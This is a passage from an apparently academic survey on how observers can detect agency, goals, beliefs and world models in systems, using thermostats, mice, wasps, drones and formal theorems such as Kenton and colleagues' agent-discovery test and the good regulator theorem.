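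To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. The mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the position is how slippery the ice is, the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the one for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

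Suppose the observer puts the mouse on the middle square hundreds of times. Secretly moving the cheese to the left once changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse still goes right and probably misses the cheese. If the observer keeps the cheese mostly on the left from then on, a mechanism has changed, and a mouse that learns from earlier occasions will change its rule. The observer records the new rule after the learning has settled.

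The procedure then looks for direct effects among all six variables. To test whether one variable affects another, the observer holds the other four fixed, varies the first, and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. The observer must check 30 ordered pairs, each under every setting of the other four variables, which is practical in a simulation but hardly practical with a live mouse. The interesting results are that the decision rule responds to the slipperiness of the ice and to the location of the cheese.

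### Telling a goal from a means

The mouse responds to the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate what an agent wants from what merely helps the agent get it, Kenton and colleagues call some effects on its decision rule "terminal". An effect is terminal if it passes two checks that involve cutting causal links with the agent's knowledge.

An observer can test whether a variable is a goal or only a means by cutting its effects on everything downstream and checking whether the mouse still adapts. If the mouse gets cheese at random, wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to care about its position, and its decision rule stops responding to the ice. The effect of the ice is therefore not terminal, and the position is only a means. Nothing in the model is downstream of getting the cheese, so the rule still responds to the cheese's location in this test.

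The other check cuts the decision off from everything downstream of it. If the mouse's choice has no influence on where it ends up, it has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so the response should disappear. This check rules out changes that have nothing to do with the decision's consequences. For example, the electrician who rewires the heat pump might also knock the thermostat and shift its calibration. The thermostat's rule would change along with the pump, but it would have changed just as much if the wire between them had been cut.

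A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal effect, and it is something an agent wants if its mechanism produces one. The procedure therefore identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as the mouse's goal, without being given any information about which variable belongs to an agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy, that they break ties consistently, and that only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the terminal way. The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, which means that nothing else behaves as agents do in these checks. A sceptic who thinks that simple machines can pass the checks would deny this. Kenton and colleagues allow that, without the stronger assumptions, the procedure may find agents that aren't there. Ashby's homeostat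 doesn't fit the assumptions, because it takes the first setting that keeps the needles steady, whether or not a better one exists.

The answer also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse's position becomes the last variable its choice affects, and the procedure identifies being on the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. A longer experiment with the same variables would give the same result.

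### The thermostat and its designers

If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat behaves the same way as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater worked this way. If the observer counts the design process as part of the system, the policy does adapt, and the thermostat and its designers together are an agent.

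They reach similar conclusions about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because of how each responds to change. The policy is usually frozen once training ends, so if the controls are then reversed, the program keeps pressing the buttons that used to earn rewards. Training it again with the reversed controls would produce a different policy.

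Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This is persuasive for the thermostat, whose rule makes sense only because somebody wanted warm rooms. It also separates the thermostat from the rock, since the hillside would not have supplied a larger rock if the pipe had been wider. The general claim comes close to Dennett's design stance.

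Counting a device together with its makers makes the test very generous. A doormat and its makers pass too, because the doormat would have been different if shoes had picked up glue instead of mud. The makers do all the adapting, so an observer could reasonably take the result as evidence about them only. Which verdict is more useful depends on the question. The narrow verdict, on the thermostat alone, is better for predicting what it will do tonight, after the electrician's mistake. The wide verdict, which includes the makers, helps to explain why the thermostat has the rule it has and to predict what next year's model will do.

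### Adaptation without retraining

The conclusion about frozen policies needs to be reconsidered, because many trained models now adapt while they run. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, but their behavior depends on a record of what has happened so far. Amir Moeini and colleagues surveyed such systems in 2025 under the name "in-context reinforcement learning". These systems can get better at an unfamiliar task by using their earlier attempts and the results, without retraining.

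Suppose a network plays the mouse. It trains on thousands of runs of 50 trials each. In each run the cheese is mostly on one side, but the side varies from run to run. After each trial, the network sees where the cheese was. If both sides are equally likely at the start, finding the cheese on the right twice in a row makes the odds 81 to 1 that it is mostly on the right in that run. A well-trained network would soon go right in some runs and left in others, with the same weights.

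This network passes the test for changes in the location of the cheese. The observer changes a mechanism for a whole run, gives the system time to learn, and finds that its choices have adapted to the change. A network trained with the cheese always on the right would fail. Kenton and colleagues said only that frozen policies fail "in general", so their claim allows for exceptions like this one. But such exceptions are no longer rare, so an observer who knows that the weights are frozen still has to test the running system.

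A system that passes the test may adapt to only some changes. If the ice behaved the same way in every training run, the network might respond promptly when the cheese moves but keep going the wrong way when the ice changes. Homeostats and animals have similar limits. It therefore makes more sense to report which changes a system adapts to than to report that it is adaptive.

Whether the network's policy changed depends on how a policy is defined. If a policy is the rule that maps everything a system has sensed to what it does, the network has a single, unchanging policy for all 50 trials, which includes going left after seeing cheese on the left. The same is true of the homeostat, and of any learner whose way of learning stays the same. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the mouse's decision rule for one trial at a time. To say that a policy has adapted, an observer therefore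 has to decide what counts as a trial. This is easy for a mouse that is repeatedly put back on the same square, but for a language model halfway through a long conversation, several answers would be reasonable.

### Three classes of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, the paper arguing that a thermostat lacks true agency, looks for the difference inside the system. It sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into a response R, and ε stands for random noise.

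A Class I system has no memory. It multiplies its input by some factor, which may drift over time but never depends on the input:

R = αI + ε

A Class II system transforms its input in a more complicated way and can remember past inputs, but the transformation T follows a fixed law:

R = T[I] + ε

In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

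T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, but belonging to Class III is not sufficient for agency. The classification can therefore only rule out candidates.

The paper illustrates the classes with three simulated devices. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. When the researchers drove it with a regular wave and plotted output against input, the plot traced the same loop repeatedly. This loop indicates memory because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. The Class III example is a memristor with extra parts that slowly adjust how strongly it responds, based on its recent activity. Its loop shifted and changed shape over time.

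The paper calls its Class I example a thermostat, but the simulated device is a timer, because a clock signal switches it between two settings regardless of the input. The paper also lists on/off thermostats under both Class I and Class II, though a measurable scheme ought to put the simplest case in one class. McCarthy's thermostat would belong in Class II, because its output depends partly on past readings.

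The border between Class II and Class III, the one that matters for agency, causes more trouble. The memristor's response changes with its internal state, but the paper keeps it in Class II because the law governing that state is fixed. The adaptive memristor also follows fixed laws, with a few more internal quantities, so an observer could count those quantities as part of its state and put it in Class II too. The paper places recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in Class III, although their weights are usually fixed after training. The classification depends on which changing quantities the observer counts as memory and which as changes in the rule, which is another form of the difficulty with the network playing the mouse.

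The researchers estimated the devices' sensitivity over short stretches of time and found that it rose in the adaptive memristor but settled to a constant in the ordinary one. They say they do not aim to quantify adaptivity precisely. The rise doesn't establish that the adaptive memristor belongs to Class III, because a part warming up could also cause it, and Class I explicitly allows for drift with outside causes. To show that a device belongs to Class III, an experimenter would have to change its output and test whether that changes its later sensitivity.

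Even a clear Class III result would be weak evidence of a richer agent. The adaptive memristor adjusts itself to keep the average and variability of its internal state near two set values. According to the paper, it does not learn, and in effect it is a controller of its own activity. Nothing in the simulation depends on whether the memristor's output affects the outside world, so the memristor couldn't respond to a change in that effect. The proposal may be reasonable as a necessary condition, but the reversed-heater test comes closer to what an observer wants to know.

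### The wasp and the cricket

Behaviour that looks flexible can turn out to be rigid when an observer makes the animal repeat it. The favourite example in cognitive science is the digger wasp Sphex. The female stings a cricket to paralyse it, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In the popular version, she did this 40 times and never pulled the cricket straight in.

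Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this version, which Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, to a 1963 book by the engineer Wooldridge. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The French naturalist Henri Fabre published the original experiment in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket 40 times, but he also described a second colony of the same species, whose wasps caught on after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from a book that also mentioned a contrary result in the same paragraph.

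Later observers found everything in between:

| Observers | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp pulled the prey straight in after four to seven repeats, on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp broke the pattern |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
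| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times and 10 broke the pattern |

Of the other nine wasps in Jane Brockmann's study, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. When she tested 14 wasps again, four stayed in the loop and five got out of it.

These results can be explained in part by the difference between a disturbance and a change of mechanism. The first time somebody moves the cricket, the wasp faces a disturbance and corrects it by bringing the cricket back to the threshold. By the tenth time, the mechanism has changed, because a cricket left at the door no longer stays there. A wasp that keeps bringing the cricket back treats every removal as a new disturbance, while one that starts to drag it straight in has changed her policy to fit the new consequences. On this reading, Fabre's first wasp behaved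 like a controller and the Peckhams' wasp like a simple learner.

But repetition doesn't prove that a wasp can't learn. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn another way of turning. Brockmann thought repeated visits were almost certainly useful, since prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. An observer who assumes that the wasp's only aim is to get the cricket indoors will therefore see the repetition as pointless, even though it may serve another purpose.

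One rigid routine is also weak evidence about the rest of an animal's behaviour. Baerends's wasps looked after several nests at once, and a single inspection of a nest affected how many caterpillars a wasp brought to it for the rest of that day and the next. Teschner watched another wasp try six times to get a caterpillar into a burrow on a steep sandy slope, but the caterpillar kept sliding away before the wasp could turn and grab it. On the seventh attempt, the wasp held it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned. That one observation could be luck, but nobody would expect it from the story of the cricket.

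Keijzer suggests that people keep telling the wasp story partly because they automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and the wasp first looks like an agent and then suddenly like a non-agent.

### When people see a complex mind

Formal tests check for a rule that changes. People often judge what sort of mind something has without evidence of such a change, as Pantelis and Feldman (2010) found in *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*. They showed adults triangles that moved about a screen, each following its own program. Each program had six numbers, one for each range of distances, that set how strongly the triangle accelerated toward or away from its nearest neighbour. The programs did not change with experience.

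In the first experiment, eight students each watched 220 scenes of 15 seconds and judged whether a white triangle behaved more like the red ones or the blue ones. Pantelis and Feldman used these judgements to map the 12 programs, placing those that people found similar close together. One direction on the map had a correlation of 0.80 (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary) with one of the six numbers, which controlled what a triangle did when its nearest neighbour was 10 to 17.5 body lengths away. In a second experiment, seven students used a mouse to move a disc among the triangles and picked out the odd colour. The same number stood out again, with a correlation of 0.62, although triangles spent more time at three of the other distances.

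People can therefore recover part of a hidden rule from a few seconds of movement. A follow-up experiment suggested that this part of the rule affects how friendly or hostile a triangle looks. But the students judged which triangles seemed alike, not how complex they seemed, and the experimenters had encouraged them to think of the triangles as alive. All 12 programs were equally simple. If a student saw one triangle as hostile and another as curious, the difference came from six fixed numbers and the crowd around each triangle.

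Unpredictable behaviour can also make a thing seem to have a mind. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 49 students about their computers. Those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the machine appeared to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52. This may partly reflect idiom, since English speakers often say that about things that don't work as they should. When another group of 63 was asked whether the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation with malfunctions was 0.34.

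Waytz and colleagues then varied predictability directly in an experiment. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. In the unpredictable version, Clocky did one or the other, and the owner could not choose which. Participants rated how far each gadget had intentions, consciousness, emotions and similar traits, and were told to take the questions literally. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

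The difference is reliable but small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most participants evidently did not think an alarm clock was conscious. The unpredictable gadgets were also harder to control, so it is difficult to tell whether unpredictability or difficulty of control mattered. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they didn't simply like them more. People also don't seem to think of human movement as unpredictable, since 24 of 39 people in a follow-up said predictable movement was more typical of humans.

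Waytz and colleagues attribute the effect to people's wish to understand and master their surroundings. People know a lot about human minds, so they draw on that knowledge when a machine puzzles them. In a later study, giving people an incentive to predict a thing's behaviour accurately also made them more inclined to see it as human-like.

This tendency leads people to different judgments than the test with the reversed heater does. A learner that has found the cheese becomes easier to predict, while a thermostat with a loose wire becomes harder to predict and worse at its job. Yet the thermostat's owner may well be the one who says it has a mind of its own. In their final study, Waytz and colleagues found that thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. But if Clocky runs or jumps at random, a theory about its wishes won't help its owner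 guess what it will do next.

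## When control justifies attributing beliefs or a world model

An observer who finds that something keeps a room at 20 degrees has found a controller. Whether that controller also has beliefs about the room, or a model of it, is a separate question. Theorists give widely different answers, partly because some ask what an observer may consistently attribute to a system, while others ask what a system must have learned to succeed.

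### A thermostat with eyes and ears

In *True Believers*, Dennett starts with a simple thermostat, whose mechanism could just as well regulate a water tank, and imagines improving it. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more to do, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

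His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An observer can interpret a system's states as being about any surroundings in which the system would work equally well.
2. The simple thermostat would work in many surroundings, so its "belief" is hardly about this room.
3. Each new kind of sensor or action rules some of them out. A water tank has no shivering occupants, and weather stripping doesn't keep it warm.
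4. Eventually nobody can think of anywhere else the system would work. At that point, an observer should say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

Dennett added that complexity settles the interpretation in practice but never in principle. For example, the improved thermostat would work just as well in a computer simulation that fed it suitable pictures and sounds.

The sensors have to pick up different things, and the system has to use them together. The number of sensors can't be what matters, since a thermostat that averages twenty thermometers would still work in a tank. Step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because a key may fit only one lock in the world, yet nobody thinks it has beliefs about that lock. Dennett could reply that treating the improved thermostat as a believer lets us predict a great deal, while treating the key as one lets us predict nothing new. The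 thermostat would also meet Bennett's unity condition, because lighting the boiler, ordering oil and sealing a window have little in common except keeping the room warm. The argument about surroundings therefore works best as an account of what a system's beliefs are about, once there is some other reason to think it has beliefs.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Ashby, who built the homeostat, later argued that a successful regulator must be a model of what it regulates. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which suggests that the two match part for part.

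The theorem itself is weaker. It measures success by how low the entropy of the outcome is, so a perfect regulator always produces the same result. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a heater has two settings. On a cold day, the high setting brings the room to 20 degrees and the low one to 12. On a mild day, the low setting brings it to 20 and the high one to 28. A regulator that uses high on cold days and low on mild days always produces 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. If it tossed a coin on cold days instead, the room would be at 12 degrees on a quarter of all days, and the entropy would rise to 0.81 bits. Choosing at random never does better than the best fixed responses, so at least one of the best regulators has a single response to each state of the system.

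Here, "model" means only that fixed response. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that such a regulator is equivalent to one that works out the system's state and then chooses an action, but it need not work out the state internally. The response can even be the same in every state. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing, and by this definition doing nothing is a model of the weather. The theorem also excludes regulators that are equally successful but needlessly complicated, so it doesn't establish the claim in its title about every good regulator.

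Wentworth's repaired version adds a condition under which the best minimal regulator must construct a model. Roughly, the regulator has to store information before it receives the input that specifies which of many tasks it will face, so it can't keep only what one task requires.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out the internal model principle in control theory. According to this principle, a controller that completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and keeps doing so when the details of the system change a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

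The heater with a gain of 20 never quite brought the room to 20 degrees, because it produced heat only while there was a shortfall. To remove the shortfall, the controller has to go on heating when the error is zero, so it needs to store how much heat to supply. Let a be the outside temperature, h the stored amount of heating and x the room temperature, and let k set how fast the controller corrects its error:

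x_t = a + h_t

h_(t+1) = h_t + k(20 − x_t)

When it is 0 degrees outside, the stored value and the room temperature both settle at 20. If the outside temperature drops to −10, the room drops to 10. With k at 0.5, the room then warms to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 degrees, approaching 20 as the stored value approaches 30. Steady weather stays the same from one moment to the next, as does the stored value when the error is zero, and this shared rule is the copy. To cancel a daily cycle of warm afternoons and cold nights completely, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

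An observer can even calculate the outside temperature from the stored value h, as 20 minus h, although the controller has no sensor outdoors. But an open window that would cool the room by five degrees has the same effect on h as a five-degree fall outside. The stored value represents the total heat loss, whatever the cause, so it is a very simple model. A controller that tolerates a small error, like the one with a gain of 20, doesn't need the stored value at all.

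### A belief for every regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that applies to all good regulators, but they redefine having a model. Under their definition, a system has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to its internal states and those beliefs change as a reasonable person's would.

McCarthy's example is a thermostat that, when set to 20 degrees, turns the heat on at 19 and off at 21. Its only internal state is whether its heat signal is on or off. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heat is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The sensor has three readings: cold (19 degrees or below), hot (21 or above) and in between. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heat on, its temperature goes to 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on.

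The observer lists the combinations of heat setting and room temperature that occur. When the heat is on, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees; when it is off, the room is at 20 or 21. Each combination leads to another on the list, so the system never leaves the list. If the observer also counts 19 to 21 degrees as acceptable, the thermostat is a good regulator. The observer can then use the list to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When it is on, it believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, 20 or 21.

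These beliefs update correctly. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and then heats it for a minute, should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads "hot", the room must be at 21, which matches the belief attributed to a thermostat that has switched off. If it reads "in between", the room must be at 20. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is again "19 or 20", which is vaguer than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting, as long as the new belief includes every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

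Virgo and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any deterministic system that regulates something in discrete time steps. It works even for an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and the attributed beliefs are still about the organism's surroundings. But it also works for a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated that belief may be. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of how far a system is from the doorstop, and without one their theorem can't distinguish a believer from a doorstop.

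The observer chooses where the system's boundary lies, what counts as success, and which list of combinations to use, since the system does not settle these. Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are still real features of the system. The surroundings in the interpretation need not be the real ones. If the thermostat would succeed when connected to a water tank, an observer can consistently attribute beliefs about a water tank to it. This is a precise form of step 1 in Dennett's argument, and it supports his view that the fewer places a system would succeed in, the more specific its beliefs are.

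### Interpreting a machine as solving a decision problem

The thermostat's beliefs only distinguish what is possible from what isn't. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use probabilities instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe decisions under uncertainty. The world has a hidden state, which may change by itself or because of an action. Sensor readings give imperfect evidence about the state, and rewards depend on the state and the action. The best solution tracks the probability of each state and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less.

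An observer can interpret a machine as solving such a problem if each of its internal states corresponds to a set of probabilities, these probabilities change by Bayes' rule whenever the machine receives a reading, and the machine's action is the best one given those probabilities.

A machine detects one click a minute, from the left or the right. A click from the right adds one to a counter, and a click from the left subtracts one. The machine faces right when the count is zero or more, and left when it is negative. An observer might assume that food lies permanently on one side, with equal chances at the start, that three in four clicks come from that side, and that the machine earns a point for each minute it faces the food. By Bayes' rule, each click from the right then triples the odds that the food is on the right, so a count of 2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.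 A click from the left then lowers the count to 1 and the odds to 3 to 1. The best action is to face the likelier side, because the machine's direction doesn't affect the food or the clicks.

The observer could equally suppose that nine clicks in ten come from the side with the food. A count of 2 would then mean odds of 81 to 1, and the machine would still do the right thing, so nothing about the machine determines how confident it is. The attributed beliefs may also be false, since there may be no food and the clicks may come from a loose pipe. Biehl and Virgo accept this because they require only that the attributed beliefs and actions be consistent with one another, not that the beliefs be true. Orseau and colleagues instead compare descriptions by how well they predict behaviour.

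The definition also excludes approximate updating, although any real counter has a limit. If the counter can't go above 3, a further click from the right leaves the odds at 27 to 1 when they should be 81 to 1, and this interpretation fails. Yet a machine with a single internal state can meet the definition by having beliefs about a world in which nothing ever changes. The observer also has to know how the machine works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption.

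### What behaviour allows on its own

McGregor and colleagues consider only the system's policy, not its internal states. Every policy can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs in at least one way, though the interpretation may be as trivial as the lectern's. One might still hope to pick out agents with a stricter condition, such as requiring that only one policy be best given the goal and beliefs. An observer who knew the goal and beliefs could then deduce everything the system does.

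McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies that meet this condition are exactly the deterministic ones. If tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, then always choosing either action would be just as good, so the random policy can't be the only best one. If a system never acts at random, its policy is the only best one under the trivial reading that its goal is to do exactly what it does. A clock therefore meets the condition, but a person who sometimes acts at random does not. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* argues that this casts doubt on whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. The result doesn't refute their method, but it means that the separation comes from the goals they list and the weights they assign to them.

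Limits on memory change the result, because the only best policy without memory can be a random one. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off at each exit with a probability of one half, he gets home a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do.

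McGregor and colleagues also ask how attributed beliefs should change over time. In their framework, the goal is to succeed at least once, and the system may not find out whether it has succeeded. Suppose a drone without a camera or microphone is searching for a lost hiker, who is in the north valley with probability 0.9 and in the south valley with probability 0.1. On each flight, the drone visits one valley and plays a message telling the hiker which way to walk. If the hiker is in that valley, he hears it with probability 0.8. He stays where he is until the flights are over, and success means that he hears the message at least once.

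The first flight should go north, where it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The flight gives the drone no new information, so ordinary updating leaves the probability that the hiker is in the north at 0.9. But further flights matter only if he hasn't heard the message, so the best plan depends only on those cases. They have a probability of 0.18 in the north (0.9 × 0.2) and 0.1 in the south, so the north now has 0.18/0.28, or 64 percent. An observer who relied on the 0.9 might wrongly expect every flight to go north.

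| Flight | Chance of north if he has heard nothing yet | Best valley | Chance that he first hears it on this flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | North | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.64 | North | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.26 | South | 0.08 |

This plan has a 0.944 probability of success over three flights, compared with 0.893 for flying north every time. An observer can make sense of the third flight by attributing to the drone a belief that the hiker is probably in the south, although the drone has received no evidence of this and the hiker is most likely in the north. The attributed belief changes as though success had not yet occurred, even if the observer saw the hiker hear the first message. McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering.

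The observer can also interpret the drone as updating its beliefs in the ordinary way. On this reading, the drone still thinks the hiker is probably in the north, but it also thinks he has probably heard the message, and it wants him to hear it for the first time. McGregor and colleagues prove that a reading of this kind is always available when a policy is optimal without limits on memory or other resources. Both readings predict the same flights, so the observer can't use the drone's behaviour to choose between them. If the goal were instead for the hiker to hear the message as often as possible, the drone should fly north every time. The beliefs about the hiker that an observer should attribute to the drone therefore depend on the goal they attribute to it.

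### What adapting well requires

These results are little evidence of what a system must know about its real surroundings. This is harder to discuss because researchers use "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

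Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what a system must know to do well after many changes of mechanism. The system finds out what each change is but gets no practice under it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting on anyone, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

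A guessing game shows how good decisions reveal what a player knows. The player guesses whether a piece of cheese is on the left or the right, and it is normally on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter announces that she will put it on the left with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − q), so a perfect player switches from right to left when q passes 0.44. An observer who didn't know the 0.9 could calculate it from the value of q at which the player switches.

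Suppose there is also a lamp that is nearly always on when the cheese is on the right and off when it is on the left. A cook may look at the lamp to decide where to put the cheese, or the weight of the cheese may work the lamp. Records of the lamp and the cheese can look the same either way. Now the experimenter announces that she will keep the lamp off by hand. The player should guess left if the lamp guides the cook, and right if the cheese works the lamp. To guess correctly in both cases, a player has to know which causes which, or have equivalent information.

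Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all decision problems of this type, the best choices under every such change determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect the outcome. Choices that are only nearly the best determine an approximate model that may omit some weak causal links. Choosing this well under every change is much more demanding than Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, which a mouse can pass by adapting to a few changes. The theorem applies only where the decision doesn't affect the environment, as in guessing or diagnosis, so it excludes the thermostat and its heater. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it.

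An ordinary thermostat would give little reason to attribute a world model, because it carries on as before when somebody reverses the heater. Dennett's improved thermostat could receive information about the reversal. If it adjusted correctly to that and to a wide range of other announced changes, the observer would have evidence that it had information about how the real room works. This evidence would be much harder to dismiss than a consistent interpretation, since even a doorstop can be consistently interpreted as having beliefs.

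### Many goals in one world

The follow-up paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and changes the goal. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. It shows how to recover this estimate by giving the agent a choice between two goals and watching its first action.

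The mouse on the icy floor ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. Suppose an agent in its place will try to go right 100 times, and must first commit to one of two goals, ending up on the right at most k times or more than k times. A perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is 74 or less, and "at most k" when k is 75 or more. The switch at 75 out of 100 gives the probability of 0.75.

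For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability, n is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.75, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.065 of the truth. If n is 10,001, it is within 0.0065. An agent that can pursue long sequences of goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, because its policy puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

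Hardly any real system is reasonably good at every goal up to a given length. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, where every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This is encouraging, but the environment was small and the agents could see its full state.

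*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act partly at random, δ must be below 0.5, half the original theorem's limit, and the model recovered from them is less accurate. So these agents still need information about the world, although in McGregor and colleagues' framework a random policy can't be the only best one.

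The two kinds of flexibility require different knowledge. An agent that pursues new goals in an unchanged environment needs to know what its actions lead to, but it may not need to know whether the lamp moves the cheese or the cheese controls the lamp. An agent does need to know which causes which if it has to cope with someone tampering with the lamp.

Neither theorem shows that a system contains internal states that stand for its environment. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and the same questions would recover the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that an agent need not plan with the model its policy encodes. To find out what a system uses, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study by Li and others of a network trained to predict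 legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that the network used this representation, although a record of where the pieces are is less than a model of what each action would lead to.

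## Drawing the boundary: one agent or several in the same system

Most of the tests so far begin after the observer has decided what to test, such as the thermostat on the wall or the mouse on the ice. But it isn't always obvious how many candidate agents there are. Two heaters with the same setting can look like one stronger heater. So can two with different settings, and the observer may then infer a goal that neither has.

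### Two devices at odds

Two heat pumps, one on the east wall of a room and one on the west, each have their own thermostat. Each can heat or cool, with a gain of 10. Somebody has set the east pump to 20 degrees and the west pump to 24, and it is 10 degrees outside. Let h_E and h_W be the degrees of warming that the pumps supply, with negative numbers for cooling. The formula for the heated room becomes

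x = a + h_E + h_W

h_E = 10(20 − x)

h_W = 10(24 − x)

Putting the last two equations into the first gives x = (a + 440)/21, so the room settles at 450/21, or 21.43 degrees. One controller with a gain of 20 and a reference value of 22 gives exactly the same expression. Suppose this single controller also works through two pumps, and sends both the same signal:

| What the observer does | Two controllers, set to 20 and 24 | One controller, set to 22 |
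|---|---|---|
| Reads the room temperature at 10 degrees outside | 21.43 | 21.43 |
| Reads it again at 0 degrees outside | 20.95 | 20.95 |
| Records the pumps' outputs at 10 degrees outside | −14.3 east, +25.7 west | +5.7 each |
| Switches off the east pump | 22.7 | 20.9 |
| Switches off the west pump | 19.1 | 20.9 |

An observer who only opened windows and read the thermometer would calculate a reference value of 22 whether the room had one controller or two, even though neither of the two is set to 22. The observer could detect the conflict from the pumps' outputs, because one pump cools the room while the other heats it.

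The electricity bill would also reveal the conflict. If cooling the room by one degree takes as much electricity as heating it by one degree, the two pumps use enough electricity for 40 degrees of heating to warm the room by 11.4. The total stays at 40 in any weather between −20 and 64 degrees, because whenever one pump heats more, the other cools less by the same amount.

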